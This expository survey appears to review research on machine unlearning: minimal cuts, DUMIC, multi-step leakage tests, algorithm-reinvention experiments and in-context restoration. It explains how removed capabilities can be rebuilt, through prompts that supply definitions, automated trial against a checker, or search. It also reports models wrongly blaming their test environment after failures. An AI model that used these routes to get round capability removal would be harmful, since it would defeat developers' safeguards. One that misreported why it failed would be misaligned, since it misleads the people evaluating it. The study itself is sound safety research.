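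Starting with the fact that appears in the most derivations can lead to more removals than necessary. Suppose fact A forms a derivation with each of B₁, B₂ and B₃, and that B₁ also forms one with C₁, B₂ with C₂, and B₃ with C₃. A appears in three derivations and every other fact appears in at most two, so this method removes A first. The three remaining derivations have no facts in common, so breaking them takes three more removals, for a total of four. Removing only B₁, B₂ and B₃ would have broken all six derivations.

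Even listing the derivations can be too much work. If a target depends on twenty intermediate facts and each of those has two possible sources, there are 2²⁰ derivations, more than a million.

Wu and colleagues settle for sampling minimal cuts. Their program removes a random fact from each unbroken derivation of the target, treats each removed fact as a new target, and finally puts back any fact it removed unnecessarily. Repeating this produced between 6 and 17 different minimal cuts for more than half the facts in their data.

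### The 2024 test

The data describe 100 fictitious people, with 400 family relationships, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deriving relationships. Wu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on all 700 facts. They then tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO, *task vector* and *Who's Harry Potter*. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it has overlearned the target, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy, but only to make the words that the copy favours less likely in the original's output.

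For each attempt, the researchers took the minimal cut that best matched what the method had removed. They measured how much of that cut was gone and how many of the other facts survived. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage. But no method, on average, removed at least 80% of a cut while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, keeping 77%. Other family relationships were lost most often. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, about 60% of them survived, compared with more than 80% of the biographical facts.

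Even requiring a method to remove 80% of a minimal cut is lenient, because if the cut has five facts and the method removes only four, the rules can still derive the target.

The percentages are a poor guide to current systems, because all four models are long out of date and the two larger ones generally did better than the two smaller ones. The definition has held up better, and later researchers have built on it.

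### Clues that fall short of proof

Nobody has a complete list of rules outside an invented family, so Wei and colleagues worked without one. They questioned the unlearned model about facts connected to the target, collected those it was still fairly confident about, and gave them to OpenAI's o4-mini. They instructed o4-mini to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the target, using no outside knowledge.

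The tests covered 200 targets on each of two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In most cases, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective when the rating included the supporting facts. Methods that preserved knowledge near the target also tended to preserve the supporting facts, which makes sense because those facts are near the target too.

One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned high confidence to this fact. But it still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and retained the fact that this company owned Brookfield Place, and o4-mini inferred the target from these. The remaining facts make the target a good guess without strictly implying it, and a good guess may be all that someone trying to recover the fact needs. A developer who blocked every strict derivation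 could still leave clues like these in the model.

### DUMIC

A model can still infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings after that fact is removed, if it retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues presented Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), a method that searches the model itself for such supporting facts and then selects which to remove. They tested it on the Harry Potter novels.

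1. *Search.* Ask the model for facts about Ron and note every name in its answer. Add names that appear in the activity of the model's middle layers but not in the answer, using a technique called the Jacobian lens. Ask the model how each name is related to Ron. Then do the same for each new name, up to a fixed number of steps, looking for chains of facts that reach Ginny.
2. *Select.* Have a language model judge whether the facts in each chain really support the target, and discard chains that merely connect the two names. Then test the original model with a multiple-choice question on each remaining fact, and keep the facts it knows with enough confidence.
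3. *Sever.* Give each fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. Add the target to this set and apply an ordinary unlearning method, such as gradient ascent.

The search takes about 80 seconds per target on one of the two models they tested and 158 on the other.

As an example of the last step, suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.7 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. One chain runs through each parent. The cut with the lowest total confidence, 1.3, removes both facts about Ginny's parents and keeps both facts about Ron's.

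DUMIC avoids the hard problem of finding the best cut by treating each derivation as a route through a network from one name to another. Computers can quickly find the smallest set of links whose removal disconnects two points in a network, even if there are too many routes to list. But this approach can remove too much, because parts of different derivations may join into a route that doesn't support the target fact, and the cut has to break that route too.

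Confidence is also a rough measure of a fact's importance. A model may assign high confidence to a trivial fact and lower confidence to one that supports many others. Peter Gärdenfors, who helped develop the 1985 theory, proposed ranking beliefs by how much they explain, so that a person gives up single facts before laws of nature.

### What the cut achieved

Wang and colleagues used all seven novels to build a reference network of 4,122 facts. They tested two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. Of the facts each model knew, they chose the 100 with the most supporting chains as targets. They then compared removing only the targets, the targets and every supporting fact the search had found, and the targets and the cut. These are the results for gradient ascent on Gemma.

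| What was removed | Facts | Effectiveness | Nearby knowledge | General knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 100 | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.740 |
| Targets and all support | 639 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.738 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the cut | 232 | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.756 | 0.698 |

Nearby knowledge is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answers as it did before.

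Removing all the supporting facts severely damaged the model. After a single pass through the 639 facts, it changed its answer to every question about nearby facts and got nothing right on the reasoning test. The perfect effectiveness score is misleading because a chain counts as broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong, so a model that gets everything wrong scores 1.000.

With the cut, effectiveness was higher than when removing the targets alone, and the model kept slightly more of its nearby knowledge, though it lost some reasoning ability. But 0.690 is well short of 1, partly because the search misses many valid chains. On Gemma it found 1,376, about half as many as the reference network contained, and it found none for 7 of the 100 targets. Without the Jacobian lens, it would have found none for 24.

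The search found more of the chains on Qwen. With gradient ascent, the cut scored 0.926, compared with 0.799 for the targets alone, but the score for nearby knowledge fell to 0.745. Some of the gain came from more training. When the researchers enlarged the target-only set to 236 examples, the same number as for the cut, it scored 0.871, so choosing supporting facts accounts for less than half of the improvement in this case.

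The method also worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, average effectiveness across five unlearning methods was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The researchers had ranked the targets by number of supporting chains, and they suspect that the search covered the lower-ranked ones less well. A subject like virology contains far more than 200 facts.

### Confidence in the ingredients

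For each chain, the effectiveness score measures how far the model's confidence has fallen in the fact it is least sure of. It doesn't test whether the model can derive the target. If the model's confidence in a chain's two facts was 0.9 and 0.8 before unlearning and 0.9 and 0.4 afterwards, the chain scores 0.5, provided the model still answers both questions correctly.

This measures how much of the material for deriving the target fact remains. A model that has all of it may still fail to combine it, and a model with a high score may derive the fact through a chain of reasoning that isn't in the reference network.

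*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests the unlearned model itself with questions that take several steps. If a model is supposed to forget that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, a tester should also ask it which physicist who developed relativity won one. On Llama-3-8B, NPO scored 0.635 for forgetting on direct questions but only 0.406 on multi-step ones. This gap isn't inevitable, because the paper's own method, which trains the model to keep neighbouring facts while it forgets the target, scored 1.000 on both. The model's score for unrelated knowledge fell only from 0.728 to 0.698.

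The size of the gap also depends on the form of the question, so results from one form can't be assumed to hold for the others. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested models with up to 32 billion weights on six forms of reasoning. On the largest model, NPO reduced accuracy by 59% on direct questions and 66% on questions that chain two facts together, but by only 16% on questions that the model could answer by ruling out alternatives. Gradient ascent reduced the same model's accuracy by about 18% on both direct questions and those answerable by ruling out alternatives, but by 56% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false conclusion.

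In these tests, the removed fact is usually an unstated step in reaching a different answer. For example, after a model has supposedly forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, testers ask it on which continent he held citizenship. If it answers "Europe", the unlearning may only have suppressed the fact, or the model may have guessed from his name, so the answer alone doesn't show that the model rebuilt his citizenship from other facts.

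### Facts that nothing else implies

A stranger's birth year is different because the model is unlikely to know anything else that implies it. Only that one fact has to be removed, and there are no supporting facts to search for.

If the remaining facts don't determine the stranger's birth year, the model cannot recover it by reasoning. Two worlds could agree on everything the model still knows, with the stranger born in 1961 in one and in 1962 in the other. Any derivation from the shared facts gives the same year in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

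The same kind of argument can confirm that a cut has worked, by describing a world in which all the remaining facts and rules hold but the target is false. After the two-fact cut in the family example, the only fact left in the model is that Camila and Xavier are married, and they could be married without having any children.

Even when no rule leads to a fact, other facts can make it easier to guess. None of the 48 rules that Wu and colleagues used leads to a birth year, a birthplace or a job. But to make the family realistic, they chose each child's birth year to fit the mother's, gave most children a parent's birthplace, and picked jobs to suit the period. Someone who knows that a mother was born in 1930 can't derive her son's birth year but can rule out 1900. If twenty equally likely years remain, a guess has a 5% chance of being right.

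Removing an independent fact is also a good way to block a derivation, because the model can't derive that fact again. If the removed fact follows from other facts, the developer has to block its derivations too. In the family example, removing "Wyatt's father is Xavier" works only because the model's remaining facts don't imply it. If the model also had the fact that Wyatt has a brother whose father is Xavier, and a rule that brothers share a father, it could derive that Wyatt's father is Xavier and then that Camila's child is Wyatt.

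## Whether models rebuild missing knowledge by reasoning

One argument against relying on removal is that people first developed every dangerous technology without a textbook that explained it, so a capable enough model could do the same, whatever its developer left out of the training data. If so, the only lasting protection is a model that declines to help.

History establishes part of this. If people have already built a technology, some finite sequence of steps leads to it, whereas no such sequence trisects a 60° angle with Euclid's tools. Premise 1 therefore holds for anyone who has everything the inventors had.

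The inventors usually had laboratories. If one of their steps was an experiment whose outcome nobody could have predicted, a model can't get that outcome by reasoning alone, just as it can't work out a stranger's birth year. The search for a route can also be slow. Geometers took nearly two thousand years to find out how to do without the straightedge. A capability can be rebuilt "in principle" if any route to it exists, but Premise 3 requires a route that this system, or someone using it, will find.

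The model does have one advantage over the inventors, who didn't know whether the technology they were looking for was possible. Anyone who asks a model to rebuild a known technology already knows that it is.

### Removing a result and asking for it back

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed a direct test. An *ablation* is an experiment that removes part of a system to find out what that part was doing. Yang's interest was in science rather than safety. When a language model produces a theorem or an algorithm, it is hard to tell whether the model worked it out or remembered it. The test goes like this:

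1. Choose a result that a computer can check.
2. List its *forget-closure*, which is every statement and paraphrase of the result, the lemmas that support it, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it.
3. Unlearn all of this, then look for leftovers with rephrased questions, probes of the model's internal activity and attempts to revive the result with a little fine-tuning.
4. Give the model only the permitted axioms and tools, and ask for the result. A program that checks proofs, or a hidden set of tests, decides whether the model has succeeded.

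Yang's example of an algorithm is Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP), which finds a short text, called the pattern, inside a longer one. The obvious method compares the pattern with the text letter by letter from every starting position. With a pattern of 1,000 letters and a text of a million, that can take almost a billion comparisons. KMP uses the letters that have already matched to work out how far it can move the pattern, so it never goes back in the text and needs at most about two million comparisons.

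A forget-closure is much larger than a cut and serves the opposite purpose. A cut ensures that the target can't be derived from the remaining facts, while Yang's test needs the model to still be able to derive it from the axioms. But the axioms start a chain that leads to the result, so by a strict reading they belong to the forget-closure too. Whoever designs the test has to decide where the supporting lemmas end and the permitted axioms begin, and that decision largely sets the difficulty. The model may need only a single step if one lemma too many is left in, or may have to redo decades of mathematics if one too many is removed.

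Yang ran no experiment, and current unlearning methods could not have carried out the third step reliably.

### Twenty missing algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, from three models that anyone can download. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct have 4 billion weights each, and Gemma-4-12B has 12 billion. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B write out long reasoning before they answer, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct answers more directly. The researchers targeted only the algorithm and left related knowledge alone.

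They began by training each model to give refusal-style answers to questions about the algorithm. Then the model wrote a group of answers to each question, and a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave an answer 1 point if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training made an answer more or less likely according to

(score − group average) / standard deviation.

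If two answers in a group of eight score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so those two get +1.7 and the other six get −0.6. If all eight score 0, the model learns nothing because they all score the same. This happened at the start, so the refusal stage was necessary. After unlearning, between 90% and 96% of each model's answers to test questions, averaged over the 20 algorithms, revealed nothing about the missing algorithm.

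The models then had to solve programming problems that call for the missing algorithm. They could run code, and a program counted as a success if it passed a set of tests within a time limit based on that algorithm's speed. After a failed submission, the same unlearned model diagnosed what was wrong. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint about the approach, and 128 with a step-by-step description in words. The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, how many of the 20 algorithms the model recovered at least once.

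| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Without hints, none of the models ever recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms, KMP among them. Zhao and colleagues used ratings from Luogu, a programming site, as a rough measure of difficulty. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms, and no model recovered any of the 6 hardest. (The other two are in neither group, and no model recovered them.)

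The one easier algorithm that no model found is Moore's majority vote, which identifies an item that makes up more than half of a list. It goes through the list once, keeping a candidate and a counter. If the next item matches the candidate, the counter goes up by 1, and otherwise it goes down by 1. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the new candidate. For the list A, B, A, C, A, the candidate at the end is A. Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed to find the algorithm in 128 trials without hints and in 128 with a general hint, then succeeded in all 128 when it had the steps. The algorithm takes only a few lines of code, and the model had enough compute and skill to carry it out, so the only premise that failed was that the model could find it.

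Models can also fail to rebuild a missing algorithm when they still have a closely related one. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from a starting place by repeatedly adding the remaining place nearest to the start. Prim's algorithm finds the shortest network that connects all the places. The program is nearly the same, but it adds the place with the shortest link to the network so far. Models without Dijkstra's algorithm recovered it in about half of their 384 trials, while models without Prim's recovered it in only 4.

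Feedback from a checker made the models succeed more often but didn't help them recover more algorithms. Without the checker, the models' reasoning became shorter after each failure, and some gave up or wrote that the testing environment was at fault, which Zhao and colleagues call *thought collapse*. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate was 20.5% with no checker, 30.1% when it checked itself and 36.6% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked it. It recovered 10 algorithms in all three cases, even though no algorithms had been removed from DeepSeek.

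If the trials are alike and independent, a score of zero in 128 trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 2.3%. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would score zero in 128 trials 88% of the time, but someone who let it make 10,000 attempts could expect about ten successes. These zeros are therefore good evidence that a user who tries a few times will fail, but much weaker evidence that a user who can automate the search and test every answer will fail.

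### Leftover memory and trained reluctance

Zhao and colleagues read their recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on what such models could invent. Unlearning rarely removes everything, so some of the successes may come from memory. This is likely for Dijkstra's algorithm, which had the lowest forgetting rate of the 20 algorithms in all three models, between 72% and 82%, so part of its lead over Prim's may come from memory rather than reasoning. Even the prompts without hints contained useful information. The one for Dijkstra's algorithm asked for a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of places. This revealed that such a method exists and how fast it should be, which Dijkstra did not know in advance.

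Other effects work in the opposite direction, so "upper bound" is too strong. The unlearning rewarded models for not disclosing the algorithm, so a model may avoid the algorithm even when it could work it out. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by unlearning only on questions about the concept, never on the programming problems, and they point out that hints restored much of the lost performance. That is some reassurance that the models still follow instructions, but a model could learn not to bring up an idea itself and still use one that the user has spelled out.

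Hints didn't always help, either. Hierholzer's algorithm finds a route that uses every link in a network exactly once. Even when given the steps, the three models succeeded in only 5%, 19% and 13% of trials. Before unlearning, the two models that reason at length could solve almost all of the 20 problems. Perhaps the description left something out, or perhaps unlearning damaged a skill needed to solve the problems. Unlearning certainly did some general damage. Gemma-4-12B scored 82% on a set of competition mathematics problems before unlearning, 53% after losing the Hungarian algorithm (which matches workers to jobs at the lowest total cost) and 46% after losing another algorithm. Its failures to reinvent those two algorithms may be due as much to this damage as to the difficulty of the ideas.

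In another experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged but prevented four models from writing tokens associated with the algorithm's name. The models all reason at length, and the largest has 31 billion weights. Average success fell by about 23 percentage points, although the models still solved 92.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 98.8% before. Since the weights hadn't changed, the drop can't reflect missing knowledge. The name apparently helps a model retrieve the method, so a model that fails after unlearning may also have lost this cue but kept some of the knowledge.

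These problems affect the comparison between the two Qwen models less, because both went through the same unlearning procedure. The models are the same size, and the one that reasons at length recovered algorithms more than four times as often as the other. The other model was also worse at programming to begin with, which explains some of the gap. Even so, a result for a model with a given size and training doesn't carry over to one that reasons longer.

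### Models that never read the answer

A model trained only on old text avoids both biases, since it has no knowledge of later discoveries to suppress and was not trained to hold back from discussing them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest such model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing power.

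Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, so Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text up to that year could write programs in Python. They gave each model a few example programs in its prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts but improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding program by copying that program and changing the plus sign to a minus.

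That is a real inference about how to undo an operation, but a very short one. Part of talkie's weakness comes from errors in its scanned training text rather than from missing discoveries. In the researchers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as much, for the same computing power, as one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. The filtering was also imperfect, and Levine and colleagues found that talkie knew about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would matter a lot in a test of historical forecasting, but they matter less for Python, which talkie clearly hadn't learned.

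A developer known as ricdomolm later fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of an AI agent repairing software. According to its description page, *talkie-1930-coder*, the model then fixed about 20 of 446 real software faults, or 4.5%. In *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm reports that the modern twin fixed 5.75% after fine-tuning on records from the same source. The difference is about the size of the uncertainty in the two scores. Both scores are poor by 2026 standards, but they suggest that talkie mainly lacked material about programming. Once talkie had that material, it could use it almost as well as its twin, but it had not come close to producing the material from pre-1931 knowledge.

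Physics offers a harder version of the test. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla built a model called Machina Mirabilis from text written before 1900, with such questions in mind. The cutoff date determines what evidence a model could have read. A model trained up to 1911 could have read about the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had reported as early as 1859 and which general relativity accounts for. In October 1900, Max Planck arrived at the formula that began quantum theory after hearing of new measurements of heat radiation made that year. A model whose training text stops at 1899 lacks those measurements, so if it failed to find the formula, the cause might be missing evidence rather than poor reasoning.

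### Proofs that no training text contained

In October 2026, OpenAI's models, among the most capable at the time, proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Specialists had looked for a proof for 35 years without finding one, so the models can't have reproduced one from their training data.

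*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other cases from the months in which it was written. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and an OpenAI result showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time.

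For Premise 3, these proofs show that an AI system can find a long route that no person had found. The failures of models with 4 to 12 billion weights on KMP or the majority vote therefore don't show what a leading system would do. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings extend to larger models.

The proofs don't settle whether a leading system could rebuild something that its developer had carefully removed. OpenAI's models could use the published mathematics surrounding the conjecture, including partial results and failed approaches. A developer who removes a subject along with its supporting knowledge would remove that kind of material too. Laboratories also announce the problems their models solve, which doesn't show how many attempts failed. Even frequent failures would be little comfort to someone trying to restrict a capability, because a single success can be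 enough to defeat the restriction.

### A theoretical limit on discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tried to estimate how much a model can discover from the facts in its training data. They started with Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method from 1953 that uses the number of one-off observations to estimate how much remains unseen. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the record. The estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the record is then 20 in 100.

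Facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which the paper calls *monofacts*, play the part of the one-off sightings. If they are common, many true statements are probably missing from the data, and a well-calibrated model will produce unseen statements at about the corresponding rate. Most unseen statements are false, so the researchers single out a *frontier* of plausible ones, each with a chance between α and β of being true. Let D be the probability that a statement the model produces is a true one from this frontier. Leaving out terms that become negligible with enough data, they prove that, with high probability,

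α(1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ D ≤ β(μ + c).

Here μ is the share of monofacts, c is the model's calibration error, and ρ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With α = 0.1, β = 0.5, μ = 0.2, c = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, between 0.75% and 12.5% of the model's statements would be discoveries. If frontier statements have at most an even chance of being true, the model would also make, on average, at least one false frontier statement for every true one.

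The researchers tested the main prediction by fine-tuning two models, with 12 and 20 billion weights, on sets of chemical formulas. They then asked the models for materials that first appeared in a database after the training set's date. They varied how many of the training examples had a combination of elements that occurred only once. The models found more new materials when there were more of these examples, and a similar experiment with DNA sequences gave the same result. The larger model succeeded more often when it was allowed to reason for longer, but the trend remained. The trend disappeared when the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, which made the models worse calibrated, as the theory predicts.

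Fine-tuning on the DNA task with no examples from materials science left the model far worse at finding materials, no matter how many monofacts the DNA data contained. At this scale, practice at discovery in one subject didn't make up for missing examples in another.

The bound limits rebuilding less than it appears to. It assumes that the training data contains no false statements and that each document contains one statement, but neither is true of web text. It also adds any calibration error to the ceiling. If c is 0.9, the ceiling in the example rises from 12.5% to 55%, so the bound hardly restricts a badly calibrated model.

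More important, β has to be less than 1. The paper classes a statement as obvious, and not a discovery, if the training data already determine whether it's true. That includes any theorem that follows from axioms in the training data, however hard it is to prove, and any removed fact that the remaining facts imply. The theory therefore covers educated guesses, such as which unmade material will have a certain property, but not deduction, which is how a geometer rebuilds a distance and how OpenAI's models proved the conjecture. Even for guesses, it limits only how often a single statement is right, not how many statements someone can generate and test.

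### Finding and checking

If a computer can check each answer, even a model that is right only once in 1,000 attempts is useful, because the user can wait for an answer that passes. Proofs are the ideal case, because Lean rejects any argument with a gap, and people only have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is also easy to verify, because a computer can do it by calculation. The conjecture said that certain formulas made of additions and multiplications can always be reversed, so the computer only has to confirm that the counterexample meets the conjecture's condition and gives the same output for two different inputs.

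Much of programming is nearly as easy to test. Someone looking for a way to break into a piece of software can often run each attempt on a private copy and see whether it works. A model that has lost its knowledge of hacking can therefore search for an attack by trial and error, as the models in Zhao's experiment did with algorithms, and a stronger model can search further.

Outside these fields, a test may accept worthless answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. Scientists often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables, and a standard requirement is that the reduced description can predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero meets this requirement, since it always predicts zero and is always right. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which checked whether the description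 preserved anything measurable about the original system, rejected it on all 129. A model searching for answers with only the first test to pass could choose the all-zero description.

An imperfect test can still save a lot of time when the final check is an experiment. Suppose again that one proposal in 1,000 works, but each is now a laboratory procedure that takes a week to try. Finding one that works by trying them in random order would take about 1,000 weeks on average, or 19 years. If a computer simulation accepts every procedure that works and wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about one accepted proposal in eleven will work, and the average wait falls to about eleven weeks. Better reasoning shortens the wait further by raising the share of good proposals, but someone still has to obtain the materials and carry out the experiments in a laboratory.

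## What information and help from outside can restore

The missing material can also be information. Given one circle with its centre marked, a straightedge alone can construct every point that a straightedge and compass can. Similarly, a language model may need only a sentence in its context window to regain a lost capability. Whether the starting materials in Premise 4 are available therefore depends on who is using the model and what information they can give it.

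Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning alone can't keep a model from helping with something its developer prohibits. The title is their word for giving a model knowledge through its context window, whether the model once had that knowledge or never learned it. Their argument doesn't cover unlearning for privacy, which aims to remove a person's data from the weights.

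### Tigers and zebras

The paper divides knowledge into *axioms*, which are the smallest units, and *theorems*, which combine them. Its example has six axioms, all features of animals: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. They make three theorems:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers, and removes the concept perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it still has the concept of a cat. A user who writes that a tiger is a big striped cat has given the theorem back. If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and X the questions about tigers, the claim is that

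M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X).

Better unlearning wouldn't prevent this. A model that never trained on anything about tigers still has the concepts of cats and stripes, so the same sentence can explain to it what a tiger is. The argument therefore applies to data filtering and deleted modules as much as to unlearning.

The developer could remove "striped" as well, but then the model couldn't tell a zebra from any other big animal that gallops. Preventing users from restoring a capability with facts of their own is harder than finding a cut, which only has to block derivations from the facts the model retains. The developer has to remove enough that no short addition completes a derivation.

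### What the argument assumes

*UnUnlearning* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiment. Its formula is also too broad, because the two sides match only on questions that can be answered from the prompt and the model's remaining knowledge. For example, a model told that a tiger is a big striped cat can decide whether a given animal is a tiger, but it can't work out that tigers live in Asia.

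The argument also assumes that the model learns well from its context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 documents full of material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone service. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these documents. A model without the documents solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

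Strict scoring makes these results look worse than they are. An answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a task's list, and the lists average about 17 requirements, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements. In about three quarters of the tasks it failed by a single requirement, it had the facts right but broke a local rule, for example by leaving out a warning label that the document prescribed.

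None of twelve existing methods for finding, reorganising or checking the material improved the score by a full percentage point. Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the document's rules before answering, check its draft against the list and fix any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% in their own run to 28.1% without changing its weights. Leading models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the scores probably understate what a user could restore today.

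How much a missed requirement matters depends on the capability. One mistake may stop a computer program from running but leave an explanation useful.

The prompt also has to build on something the model already knows. One sentence can restore the concept of a tiger because the model still knows about cats and stripes. A few example Python programs helped talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, very little because it knew almost nothing it could relate them to.

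It can be hard to tell whether a prompt has taught a model something or only drawn out what it had already learned. Rathi and Radford recall an early language model that could produce basic French with the right context, although its training data seemed to contain none. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a clearer case. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, still drew a recognisable Mickey when someone typed the name. The prompt supplied only the name, and the model had already learned the character's appearance, since its training data included people's own photographs of him.

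### Supplying a definition

If the model is missing only a definition, removal mainly stops people who can't supply it, such as someone who knows the word "tiger" but not what a tiger is. The model is also unlikely to bring up the subject by accident. But definitions are short and easy to copy, so removal does little to stop anyone who knows the subject or can look it up.

### Supplying facts from a search

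Most of what a developer might remove includes facts that can't be worked out from definitions, so someone has to find them. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered questions well when given summaries of biology papers, but the questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the summary. The result shows that a filtered model can find a fact on a page, but not that it can carry out a long task that depends on many such facts.

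In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) measured how search affects harmless knowledge. They trained pairs of small models on the same text, but in one model's copy they replaced most names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. That model could learn what a biography is like without learning where any particular person was born. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a pair with 1.7 billion weights each.

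| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia passages, without the passage | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| The same questions, with the passage | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Questions people typed into Google, with a search tool | 38.2 | 44.9 |
| Trivia questions, with a search tool | 55.8 | 61.7 |

With a document or a search tool, the model trained without names did better than its counterpart. It also searched on more of the Google questions (56% compared with 41%) and gave fewer answers that the search results didn't support.

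Some of this follows from the design, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions, and without a document nobody could say where PERSON184 was born. Placeholders may also make the answer easier to spot in a passage. The researchers trained both models further on each type of test, and even their largest models had only 3 billion weights. Names are also easy to restore, because the model kept the general concepts that the documents use.

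Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, studied existing gaps in training data instead of creating new ones. They used small models trained on 97 million public documents, and searched those documents to find which questions had answers that never appeared there. A model with 1.9 billion weights answered 1.5% of those questions correctly by itself and 55% when given the relevant passage. With the passage, it answered 67% of the questions whose answers were in its training data. The passage therefore restored most of what was missing. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the questions themselves, since a fact that appears nowhere in 97 million documents is probably obscure.

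How much a passage helps also depends on the model reading it. Models with 561 million parameters answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly even when the passage contained the answer.

Irrelevant material made the models worse. On the Google questions, another 1.9-billion-weight model scored 49% with only the right passage, 45% when Gu and colleagues put one irrelevant passage between the right passage and the question, and 38% when they put four there. An irrelevant passage alone led to lower scores than no passage at all. Under a closure operator, adding primitives never reduces what can be reached, but a language model can lose abilities when someone gives it more to read.

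Search errors add up over a long task, just as failed steps do. If a task needs ten missing facts, a system that independently gets each one right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. If it gets each one right 99% of the time, that rises to about 90%. Removing many facts therefore hinders a system much more when its search tool is poor.

Search can't supply what nobody has written down, such as a glassblower's feel for when the glass is ready. The system also has to know what to look for, which may be difficult if the removal erased the subject's vocabulary. A company that runs the search tool can see the queries, but it can't see a model recalling a fact from its weights.

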